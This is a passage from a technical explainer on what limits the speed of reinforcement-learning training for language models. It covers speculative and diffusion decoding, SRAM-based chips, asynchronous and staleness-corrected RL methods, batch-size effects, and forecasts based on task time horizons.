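tokens. Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs of Llama models. At 0.8, a draft of seven tokens yields about four. If the small model needs a tenth of the large model's time per token, drafting and checking together take as long as 1.7 ordinary passes, so the stream runs 2.3 times as fast. Longer drafts bring little, because the yield can never exceed five tokens while the drafting time keeps growing.

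In reinforcement learning, the large model changes with every update, so a fixed drafter gradually stops matching it. Gholipour and colleagues report that acceptance falls early in training and after large updates. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that continuing to train the drafter during the run made rollouts about twice as fast and training overall 1.7 times as fast, which implies that rollouts had taken about four fifths of the training time. *Beat the long tail* (2025) describes a method that builds drafts from recent episodes and drafts more for long problems. It cut rollout time by over 30% without changing how quickly rewards rose.

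Large batches reduce the benefit, because they leave fewer arithmetic units idle. *BubbleSpec* (2026) gives the fraction of time saved as

1 − (1 − r)(1 + m),

where r is the fraction of decoding steps that drafting removes and m is the fractional increase in the time per step. If drafting removes half the steps but makes each one 40% longer, generation takes 30% less time. If each step takes twice as long, the gain disappears. A lab that wants the full speedup for each episode therefore has to run fewer episodes per chip.

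### Filling in many tokens at once

A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many in a single pass, often improving the result over several more. If it finalizes eight tokens per pass, it needs an eighth as many passes as a model that writes one token per pass.

Tokens generated in the same pass cannot depend on each other's final values. If a sentence could end in either "New York" or "Los Angeles", a model that fills both blanks independently may produce "New Angeles". More passes can correct such errors but lose some of the speed. According to *DFlash* (2026), TiDAR, a 2025 design that drafts by diffusion and then writes token by token, does not yet fully match the quality of ordinary generation.

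Diffusion can also be used only for drafting, with the large model catching the errors. *Bastion* (2026) describes drafters of five to eight layers that fill a whole block in one pass, so drafting time hardly grows with the length of the draft. In the example above, drafting and checking seven tokens would take 1.1 passes instead of 1.7, and the stream would run 3.6 times as fast if the acceptance rate stayed at 0.8. *XPress* (2026) reports that the small diffusion drafter in *DFlash* sped up generation more than sixfold without changing the large model's output. *XPress* adds a step that makes the drafted tokens depend on each other.

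Even a one-pass drafter normally waits for the large model to check one block before drafting the next. *D3D* (2026) removes much of this wait by preparing drafts for several possible outcomes of the check while it is still running. This takes extra computation, since the program uses at most one of these drafts.

### Chips that keep the weights on board

GPUs keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory beside the processor. SRAM, the memory on the processor itself, is roughly 1,000 times faster at individual look-ups, according to AI Central's *Cerebras*, but it takes up far more space per gigabyte and costs far more.

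Cerebras makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer. Each wafer in its newest system, the CS-4, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM and a bandwidth of 43.2 petabytes per second, according to Cerebras (2026), so reading the whole memory takes about one microsecond. The highest speed the company reports for one user is over 4,400 tokens per second on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, or about 227 microseconds per token. Reading the weights therefore takes up very little of that time. Most of the rest presumably goes to arithmetic and moving results from layer to layer.

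Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX reduces the delay between chips. It spreads a model over 256 chips with 128 gigabytes of SRAM in total. A compiler schedules every transfer in advance to the exact clock cycle, so the chips don't have to coordinate transfers as they happen. Each chip can also send the first part of a result while it computes the rest. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 3,431 tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, a dense Google model, with 100,000 tokens of context. The speed was almost the same with 10,000 tokens of context.

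Frontier models run more slowly, but they have sped up a lot. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol running on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) puts this at 11 times the speed of Anthropic's Fable 5. Large speedups are also possible without specialized chips. In October 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-6 Astra that runs up to eight times faster than standard on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI used its own models to improve the software that runs on these GPUs, according to *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast* (Harris, 2026).

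Other reported speeds vary widely. The open-source serving project vLLM reports 230 tokens per second for DeepSeek V3.2, over four times what most providers achieve. According to Artificial Analysis data in *Cerebras Systems Unveils Groundbreaking AI Performance Benchmark* (Miller, 2026), the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 reached 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, 6.7 times the best GPU result. The start-up Taalas serves the small Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens per second (Willison, 2026).

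The last two columns here follow from the speeds:

| Model and hardware | Tokens per second | Time for a million tokens | Updates in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular agent tools, by NVIDIA's estimate | 60 | 4.6 hours | 470 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, vLLM | 230 | 1.2 hours | 1,800 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | up to 750 | 22 minutes | 5,800 |
| Kimi K2.6, Cerebras | 981 | 17 minutes | 7,600 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | 4.9 minutes | 27,000 |
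| GPT-OSS-120B, Cerebras CS-4 | 4,400 | 3.8 minutes | 34,000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Taalas | 17,000 | 1 minute | 130,000 |

The update counts again leave out the time taken by scoring and by the updates themselves, which would matter a great deal in the lower rows. Some of these models accept far fewer than a million tokens, so they would have to drop or summarise earlier parts of an episode that long.

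The main drawback of SRAM is its small capacity. A trillion parameters at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, which would fill twelve Cerebras wafers or four LPX systems before counting context, while seven H100s could hold them. Reinforcement learning also requires loading new weights after every update, but the wafer's external links could refill its memory in about 0.15 seconds. Taalas's approach is much less suited to training because it builds one model's weights into the circuits.

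### Dividing the reasoning

A model can also shorten an episode by splitting the task. It writes a plan, several copies work on separate parts at the same time, and one of them combines the results. The time then depends on the longest path, which consists of the plan, the longest branch and the combining step. Suppose 400,000 of a million tokens have to come in order and the other 600,000 divide into six equal branches. The longest path is 400,000 tokens plus one branch of 100,000, or 500,000 in total, so the episode takes half as long. Adding more branches could not bring the path below 400,000 tokens.

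Splitting an episode into branches doesn't reduce the total work and often adds to it, since each branch needs the shared background and the results have to be reconciled. Branches also can't use each other's discoveries until they join. Splitting therefore suits a search through many documents better than a proof in which each step relies on the one before.

Tool calls can run in parallel in the same way. *Vision-DeepResearch* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2026) trained a model to answer questions about images using dozens of reasoning steps and hundreds of search engine calls. The model can submit several cropped parts of an image in one step. If 300 searches take two seconds each, running them one by one takes ten minutes, but running them in 30 rounds of ten simultaneous searches takes one minute. The rounds still run in sequence because the model uses the results of each to choose the next searches.

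### Waiting for the world

Faster token generation does not reduce T_env. Suppose an agent working on a large program compiles and tests it 200 times, at three minutes each, which adds ten hours to the episode. If the agent also generates a million tokens, the episode takes 12.8 hours at 100 tokens per second and 10.3 hours at 1,000. Faster processors or compiling only the changed files could shorten the builds.

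Laboratory work and people are harder to speed up. A bacterial culture that grows overnight delays the next decision until morning, and so does a question to a colleague who has gone home. Simulators can replace some physical experiments and run faster than real time. OpenAI reports that its researchers often launched experiments overnight and reviewed them the next morning, and that Ultrafast now allows several rounds in a working day. Only experiments short enough to finish within the day can benefit in this way.

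When the delay is fixed, an agent can still save time by needing fewer rounds. If each experiment lasts 24 hours, ten experiments take one day when the agent designs them together and the laboratory can run them at once, but ten days when it designs each from the result of the last. The trainer can also start new episodes every hour instead of waiting for the current ones to end. This allows hourly updates, but each update uses episodes that began at least a day earlier, under a policy that has since changed at least 24 times.

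## Running many episodes at once in reinforcement learning

Thousands of episodes can run in parallel, but they end at very different times, so in synchronous training every update has to wait for the slowest episode to finish.

### One synchronous cycle

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares a training system built at the Chinese company Meituan with an ordinary synchronous run. In each cycle of the synchronous run, a model with 32 billion parameters writes 16 answers to each of 512 mathematics problems, which makes 8,192 episodes. A program marks the answers. The trainer then makes 16 updates, each from 512 episodes, and copies the new weights to the machines that generate text. On 64 GPUs, a cycle took about 23 minutes, including 14.9 minutes to generate the episodes.

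Generation usually takes up most of the cycle. Hu and colleagues put its share at 50–80%. *PEARL* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured 82% on coding tasks, even though generation had four times as many GPUs as training.

Meituan's system uses a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for turning rewards into updates. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for all answers to the same problem. The update makes the answer's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

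### Why most of the machines stand idle

At step 100 of one run, the average answer had 3,536 tokens and the longest had 30,720. Suppose each answer has its own slot on a GPU and all slots run at the same speed. The share of slot time that goes unused is then

(30,720 − 3,536) / 30,720 = 88.5%.

At 100 tokens per second, the average answer takes 35 seconds, but the update has to wait just over five minutes for the last one to finish. The idle share was about 74% at step 20, and it grew because the answers became longer during training.

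Spreading the same episodes over more GPUs helps little, because each GPU still has to read all the model's parameters for every token. When Zhu and colleagues went from 16 to 24 GPUs for generation, the time fell by only 10.3%.

### Sorting, dropping and pausing episodes

One way to avoid waiting for long episodes is to update the model on the short ones first. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts more episodes than an update needs and stops generation once enough have finished. It returns the interrupted tasks to the queue and admits no new tasks until the whole current group is done. Its strict mode restarts interrupted answers from scratch under the new policy, while its partial mode keeps the text written so far.

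In a throughput test, the share of empty slots fell from 74% to 6% in the strict mode and 3% in the partial mode. Throughput rose much less, by 8% in the strict mode and 39% in the partial mode. The strict mode discards unfinished text, and episodes that share a GPU presumably also slow each other down.

The strict mode helped learning on hard problems. After 600 updates, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 23.3% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, against 20.8% in the partial mode and 19.7% for the baseline. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the order was reversed, with the baseline at 95.2%, the partial mode at 93.6% and the strict mode at 92.0%. Part of the gain on hard problems probably came from fresher data, because three of the baseline's four updates per batch used episodes from an older policy. On logic puzzles, the partial mode's answers kept getting longer until its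 performance collapsed.

Scheduling can also save time without changing which policy generates the data. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sends each turn of an episode to a machine that still holds the episode's earlier computations, and favours short episodes when memory is scarce. When the machines have spare capacity, it drafts tokens by matching patterns in earlier episodes. Throughput rose 1.4-fold under light load and up to 1.6-fold under heavy load, and training stayed synchronous.

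A trainer can instead start more episodes than it needs and drop those still running when it has enough. This shortens the wait but removes long answers from the training data. In Meituan's logs, the most useful problems for GRPO training were those the model solved about half the time, because the rewards within each group varied most. Answers to those problems were about 30% longer than answers to problems the model nearly always solved, so dropping late answers would shift training towards easy problems. Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly by removing the rule that every task in a group must finish. Short answers came to dominate, and the model's score on logic puzzles levelled off below 1 point, while the full method reached 2.

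Partial rollouts pause long episodes at each update and resume them under the new weights. This avoids both the wait and the bias towards short answers, but the stored KV cache no longer matches the model, so the machines must reprocess the whole episode so far before continuing it. Even so, Meituan's figures imply that partial rollouts raised throughput 1.4-fold over synchronous training on 64 GPUs and 1.9-fold on 128. Another drawback is that several policies generate parts of the same episode, so it no longer shows how any one of them would have performed.

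### Training without a common stopping point

In fully asynchronous training, some machines generate episodes continuously while others update the model from whichever episodes finish next. The policy has usually changed by then, which makes the episodes stale. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides this staleness into the updates that happen while an episode is running and those that happen while the finished episode waits in a queue. Better scheduling can shorten the queue. The number of updates during an episode is its duration divided by the time between updates, so long episodes tend to be the stalest. Xu and colleagues object that short episodes also arrive first, which can skew the early batches.

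The standard correction is an importance weight. Suppose the old policy chose a token with probability 0.1, and the current policy would choose it with probability 0.2. Old episodes then contain that token half as often as new ones would, and the trainer can compensate by counting it double. In general the weight is

ρ = π_new(a | h) / π_old(a | h),

where a is the token and h is everything that came before it. For any quantity f that depends on the token,

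Σ π_old(a | h) × ρ × f(a) = Σ π_new(a | h) × f(a),

so the weighted average over old choices equals the average over new ones.

This corrects the choice of each token but not the text that led up to it. The old policy may have reached situations that the new one would avoid. To correct for the whole episode, the trainer would have to multiply the weights of all its tokens. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *BRACE* that this product drifts exponentially with length. If the new policy makes every token of a 10,000-token episode 0.1% more likely, the product is about 22,000, and that episode far outweighs the rest of the batch. If it makes every token 0.1% less likely, the episode counts for almost nothing.

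Most systems therefore weight tokens one by one and accept some error. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, a method from Nvidia, show that

error ≤ A_max × T² × κ.

A_max is the largest possible advantage, T is the number of tokens, and κ is the average drift per token, measured by how far the two policies' probabilities can differ at each position. At the same drift per token, doubling the episode's length quadruples the bound on the error, though the actual error can be much smaller.

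Training on very stale episodes can destabilise learning. A few tokens with very large importance weights can dominate an update, and capping the weights prevents this but leaves some of the error from staleness uncorrected. Old episodes also reflect the faults of an old policy, so the trainer may keep correcting a fault that earlier updates have already removed. If these corrections make the policy worse, they also move it further from the policy that generated the episodes still in progress, which makes the next updates less accurate.

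In methods that use a critic, a second model that predicts the reward, the critic's predictions also go stale. *COPC* (2026) reports that most of the asynchronous methods it tested on search tasks collapsed late in training. With corrections to both the token weights and the advantages, training stayed stable at a lag of 64 updates and ran 1.7 times as fast as synchronous training. With Zhao and colleagues' correction for the critic, training stayed stable at a lag of 50, and steps were 2.46 times as fast.

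### Several policies at once

DORA avoids mixing policies within an episode by running several versions of the model at once. Each episode uses the same version from start to finish, and new episodes start with the latest weights. As an old version's episodes finish, a scheduler moves the remaining ones onto fewer machines. Their KV caches move with them and stay valid because the episodes still use the same weights.

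On 64 GPUs, DORA cut the cycle from about 23 minutes to 15 and raised throughput 1.65-fold. On 128 GPUs, throughput rose 2.12-fold. The paper's largest figure, an 8.2-fold acceleration of rollouts, covers only the part of generation that cannot overlap with training, which fell from 14.9 minutes to 1.8. The episodes themselves did not become eight times faster. Meituan also used DORA to train a model with about 500 billion parameters on 4,096 chips, where rollouts became 3.6 times as fast for mathematics and up to 6.2 times as fast for agent tasks, whose lengths vary more. The company reports end-to-end speedups of two to four times in regular use.

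The evidence is mixed on whether answers from older versions of the model are worse. Answers from the current version were correct 58.9% of the time, and those from the previous version 55.6%. Hu and colleagues at Meituan attribute the gap to hard problems, which take longer, so their answers arrive later. They found almost no gap among problems of similar difficulty, but they measured difficulty by the share of correct answers, the same quantity they were comparing, so the gap was bound to shrink.

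The training curves are better evidence. Over 100 steps, runs that allowed a lag of one or three versions stayed close to the synchronous run, though learning was moderately slower with three. With 16 updates per version, as in the set-up above, a lag of three versions is about 48 updates.

With DORA, training must still wait for any episode that outlasts the permitted lag, because it drops an old version only when all of that version's episodes have finished.

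### One episode per task

GRPO creates a smaller waiting problem of its own, because each group must wait for its slowest answer. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) removes the groups. Its method, SAO, runs one episode per task and uses a critic to predict the reward, so each episode can go to the trainer as soon as it ends. The trainer computes importance weights from the probabilities recorded during generation and ignores tokens whose weights fall outside a fixed range, which was 0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs.

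Hou and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with batches of 128 episodes of up to 128,000 tokens each. Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, while SAO remained stable for about 1,000. On the AIME 2025 mathematics test, SAO scored 97.3%, against 93.5% for GRPO with the same filter for stale tokens and 84.2% for standard GRPO before it collapsed. Most of the improvement on that test therefore came from the filter. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, SAO scored 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for the filtered GRPO. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its training.

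FlashREINFORCE also runs one episode per task but needs no critic. It subtracts the batch's average reward from each reward and gives every episode the same total weight, regardless of length. It discards any episode whose average drift per token exceeds a threshold. Over 6,000 updates at a lag of about four, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on AIME 2024 and 2025 rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Without the threshold, the score levelled off at 30.6%. A 30-billion-parameter model trained at a lag of about eight averaged 67.1% on three mathematics tests after 800 updates, while GRPO at a lag of about one reached 60.3%. With a stricter threshold, the larger model stayed stable for 1,450 updates.

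Hu and colleagues' method at Nvidia discards whole episodes, while Hou and colleagues' method discards single tokens. When Hu and colleagues tried filtering single tokens instead, training looked healthy for a long time but collapsed by update 1,237. Hou and colleagues' runs ended at around update 1,000. They used a different measure for filtering and a much larger model, so training might have remained stable, but the runs were too short to tell.

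FlashREINFORCE also scored higher than published results for synchronous GRPO on a small mathematics model, averaging 38.0% against 36.3%. It generated half as many episodes but made twice as many sequential updates (2,000 updates of 128 episodes, against 1,000 updates of 512 for GRPO). Neither the SAO paper nor the FlashREINFORCE paper measures how much wall-clock time its method saves.

### Evolution strategies

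Evolution strategies do without token probabilities altogether. Each worker adds random noise ε to the model's parameters θ, runs a set of episodes with the altered model and reports the average score. A coordinator standardises the N scores, so that each becomes a number Z that shows how far it lies above or below the average, and then sets

θ_new = θ + (α/N) × Σ Zᵢεᵢ,

where α is the step size. The model moves towards noise that scored well and away from noise that scored badly. There is no backward pass, and a worker has to return little more than its score and the number from which the coordinator can regenerate the noise.

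*Asynchrony Is Nearly Free for Evolution Strategies on Long-Horizon LLM Agentic Tasks* (Hoy, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) tested what happens when scores arrive late. The researchers applied the old noise to the current parameters without correction. A 4-billion-parameter model learned to find and buy products in WebShop, a simulated online store. Each update used 16 altered models with 16 tasks each. The table gives the share of 128 test tasks completed exactly, after 200 updates for evolution strategies and 100 for GRPO.

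| Age of the results | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 72.7% | 77.3% |
| At most one update | 71.9% | 82.8% |
| All four updates old | 71.1% | 82.0% |
| All eight updates old | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Half fresh, the rest up to 128 updates old | 66.4% | not tested |
| All old, with the lag rising to 128 | 68.8% | not tested |

Hoy and colleagues ran each condition once, and with 128 tasks the standard error of a score is about four percentage points, so most of the differences could be due to chance. It is still striking that evolution strategies kept learning when every score after the first update was out of date.

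GRPO scored higher than evolution strategies at every lag up to four updates and damaged the model's other abilities less. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the original model scored 80.2%. Synchronous evolution strategies lowered this to 76.0%, and the run in which half the results were up to 128 updates old lowered it to 66.7%. All the GRPO runs stayed within half a point of the original. The evolution runs in the table used an estimated 40% of GRPO's compute, but Hoy and colleagues imposed most of the delays artificially and did not measure time saved.

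### What asynchrony leaves unchanged

Asynchrony keeps the hardware busy and lets updates go ahead without waiting for the slowest episode, but it does not make any episode shorter. Zhu and colleagues estimated that in an asynchronous system with unlimited GPUs for generation and one episode at a time per worker, the average episode would still take 216 seconds. Training would take only 164 seconds, so the training GPUs would be idle about a quarter of the time.

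The permitted staleness determines how many updates can happen during an episode. In the earlier example, where million-token episodes take 2.8 hours each, a 90-day synchronous run had time for about 780 updates. If a lag of eight updates is allowed, the trainer can make an update every 21 minutes, or about 6,200 in all. With a lag of 64, it can make one every 2.6 minutes, or about 50,000 in all.

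Each episode still takes 2.8 hours to finish, so when an update changes how the model plans the start of a task, it takes at least that long to see whether the change worked over a complete episode. Only about 780 such trials can run in sequence in 90 days, however many updates are made. Asynchrony therefore helps most when many small corrections from slightly old data are nearly as good as corrections from fresh data, and less when the next improvement depends on the full result of the last one.

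### When larger batches save time

Larger batches can also shorten a run by reducing the number of updates, though again only up to a critical batch size. In a Tencent study, *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (August 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues measured the effect on a fixed set of machines.

Let N be the number of episodes needed to reach a target score and q the number processed per hour. The run then takes T = N/q hours, and a larger batch (2) beats a smaller one (1) only if

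q₂/q₁ > N₂/N₁.

Running more episodes at once shortens training only if throughput rises by a larger factor than the total number of episodes needed. Throughput can rise even on fixed hardware, because more episodes share each reading of the model's parameters. In one Tencent test, a batch four times as large took 1.74 times as long to generate, a 2.29-fold gain in throughput. Doubling the batch about doubled the time for an update, from 101 to 209 seconds, so the training phase offers no similar gain.

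Li and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, on 4,853 mathematics problems, using GRPO with eight answers per problem. They increased the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. The target was an average of 77% on AIME 2024 and 2025. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Problems per update | Updates to target | Episodes to target | Hours | Minutes per update |
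|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 | 4 |
| 128 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 | 6 |
| 256 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 512 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 | 18 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 | 34 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 | 73 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 | 140 |
| 256, learning rate unchanged | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 | 10 |

With batches of 64 to 1,024 problems per update, the model learned about equally well from each episode. Going from 128 to 1,024 cut training time by 29%, with no measured increase in the number of episodes needed. At 2,048 and 4,096, the model needed 60% more episodes, which outweighed the higher throughput. The learning rate mattered just as much, since doubling the batch from 128 to 256 without changing the rate made the run 42% slower.

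The sizes of the gradients fit this pattern. While noise dominates, doubling the batch should shrink the typical gradient to 0.71 times its length. The measurements matched this closely up to 1,024 problems, but going from 2,048 to 4,096 shrank the gradient only to 0.82 times its length. Varying the number of answers per problem suggested that the effective batch size is the total number of answers. The model learned about as well with 16 answers to each of 64 problems as with eight answers to each of 128.

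A second experiment used PPO, a method with a critic, on an internal Tencent model. The model learned similarly with batches of 256 to 2,048 answers, but not with batches of 4,096. These limits are approximate, because Li and colleagues checked the scores only at intervals and changed no setting other than the learning rate.

Other work suggests that the limit depends on the training method. *Two Clocks* (2026) finds that the critical batch size falls as the learning rate rises, so the usual practice of raising the learning rate along with the batch size may lower the limit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) explains that a critic can make small batches more effective by reducing noise. But if the critic's predictions are systematically wrong, a larger batch cannot average out the error.

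The saving of 29% is small because the hardware stayed the same. The number of updates fell from 120 to 15, but each one took almost six times as long. With eight times as many machines, an update with 1,024 problems might also take about six minutes, and the whole run an hour and a half instead of twelve hours. A developer who cared only about time might choose 4,096 problems per update. That run needed 60% more episodes but only six updates. With 32 times the original hardware, it could in principle finish in about 36 minutes, provided that no episode takes longer than six minutes.

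## Whether training on longer tasks takes proportionally longer

Running more episodes at once does not make any one of them shorter. If models have to practise ever longer tasks to get better at them, each round of practice should take longer, and progress should slow.

The argument for proportionally longer training is that harder tasks take more steps, so practising them takes longer episodes. When the reward depends only on the outcome, the model gets it once, at the end. An episode ten times as long therefore takes ten times the compute, and ten times the wait, for one piece of feedback. If a long task needs at least as many pieces of feedback as a short one, training on it should take at least ten times as much compute and time.

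### One bit per episode

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much a model can learn from such feedback. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. That is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits at a success rate of 90%, and 0.08 bits at 99%. A pass-or-fail reward never provides more than one bit.

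DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used about 23,000. Ord therefore assumed episodes of more than 10,000 tokens, which gives less than 0.0001 bits of information per token. In pretraining, the first phase, when a model learns to predict text, every token provides information, which Ord put at up to 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. Pretraining therefore provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 model needed about a million output tokens, which raises the ratio to about three million.

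These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. Much internet text is of little use, while knowing whether an attempt worked is nearly always useful. The calculation also concerns compute rather than time. If 10,000 copies of a model each finish a million-token episode after 2.8 hours, they provide up to 10,000 bits in total. Low information per token increases the compute needed for training, but it slows training only if the copies cannot run in parallel.

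### Effective horizon length

Five years earlier, Ajeya Cotra had made the delay before feedback a central quantity in a forecast of when AI would transform the economy. Cotra (2020), in the draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, defined the effective horizon length H as roughly the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to a model has made it better or worse. The training compute is then

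C = F × H × K × P^α,

where F is the compute per second of the model's experience, P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of samples that a model of that size needs, with α around 0.8.

Cotra considered three ranges for H. The last column here uses round numbers near the report's central assumptions, 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and 3 × 10¹⁴ samples:

| Range of H | Middle of the range (logarithmic) | Training compute (FLOP) |
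|---|---|---|
| 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10³² |
| 17 minutes to 12 days | 9 hours | 10³⁵ |
| 12 days to 32 years | 1 year | 10³⁸ |

The model is the same size in every row, but the compute rises a millionfold from the first row to the last.

A long task can still have a short effective horizon. Much of the work in a month-long programming project gives feedback within minutes, because the program either runs or crashes. The forecast therefore depended heavily on how much useful feedback arrives early, which was mostly guesswork in 2020.

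### Tasks got longer anyway

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. A model's time horizon is the task length at which a curve fitted to its success rates crosses 50%. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The latest estimate, from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Training compute for the largest language models has grown only about fivefold a year.

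In spring 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked, in *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, what the argument for a slowdown in AI progress had missed. Patel had expected a slowdown because labs get less reward signal for their compute as tasks come to take days, and because labs had increased their reinforcement-learning compute by several orders of magnitude between GPT-4 and o3 and could not do so again straight away. Yet progress had stayed fast and might even have sped up. The contest drew over 600 essays, but the three winning essays answered other questions, about philanthropy, national policy and the labs' profits.

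The record is strongest for tasks that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam looked at real work inside AI companies and found that the horizon for 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after some adjustments, and nine at Google. OpenAI's horizon was growing much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's data.

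Even in real work, though, success rates rose by nearly as many percentage points on longer tasks as on shorter ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If length were the main obstacle, the success rate on the longer tasks should have risen less.

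### Human hours and model hours

A time horizon measures difficulty in human working time. METR (2026) describes it as the amount of sequential human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one go and looking up less. At five times human speed, a 27-hour task takes 5.4 hours, and a 90-day run has room for 400 such episodes in a row.

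A fixed speed advantage only postpones the problem, because a task twice as long for a person would still take the model twice as long. But newer models solve the same problems with fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to answer about 27% of them correctly, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December to do the same.

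That is almost a ninefold reduction in tokens in eight months. Time horizons grow almost fivefold in the same period at the current rate of doubling. If the reduction were typical, the hardest tasks a model can do could keep taking people longer without requiring more tokens from the model. One pair of models on one benchmark is weak evidence for that, but it undermines the assumption that episodes must lengthen as fast as time horizons.

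### More compute and better methods

Reinforcement learning also used very little compute at first. Suppose it uses 1% as much as pretraining. Increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%, and increasing it a hundredfold roughly doubles the total. After that, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Labs could therefore make episodes much longer for a while with little extra total compute. Epoch AI says that reinforcement learning was still a small fraction of training costs in the early days of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and o3. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 had reinforcement learning and pretraining using about the same amount of compute.

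Early growth took few resources, which explains why no slowdown came in 2024 or 2025 but not why progress stayed fast in 2026. METR looked for the cause at Anthropic from August to October. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the reason. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

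Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a way to separate compute from better methods in the years before. In their model, the time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on a multiplier A for better algorithms:

Y ∝ (A × C)^γ.

From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year, while Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year. Together these figures imply a γ of about 0.5, so with fixed algorithms, doubling the time horizon would take about four times the compute, which is more than proportional. Better algorithms supplied the equivalent of about one of those two doublings in compute.

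The evidence for this relation comes mostly from comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and does not isolate the effect of longer episodes. The relation also fits the recent past badly. For time horizons to grow tenfold a year at the same γ, compute and algorithms together would have to improve about a hundredfold a year. Under the model's assumptions, if OpenAI's spending follows the company's own projections, slower compute growth would still delay models from reaching one-month tasks from 2029 to 2033.

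Ord had argued in another essay that reinforcement learning itself responds poorly to extra compute. On a chart that OpenAI published for o1, giving the model 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. At half the slope, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. Epoch AI replied that the chart has few data points and no numbers on its compute axis, and that better algorithms can make the curve much steeper.

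Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured such curves in experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the success rate R after training with compute C to

R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the success rate before training, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B is the steepness. Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute, which is 256 times at B = 0.5 and 16 times at B = 1. Some changes to the training method raised the ceiling, while others mainly affected how quickly the model approached it.

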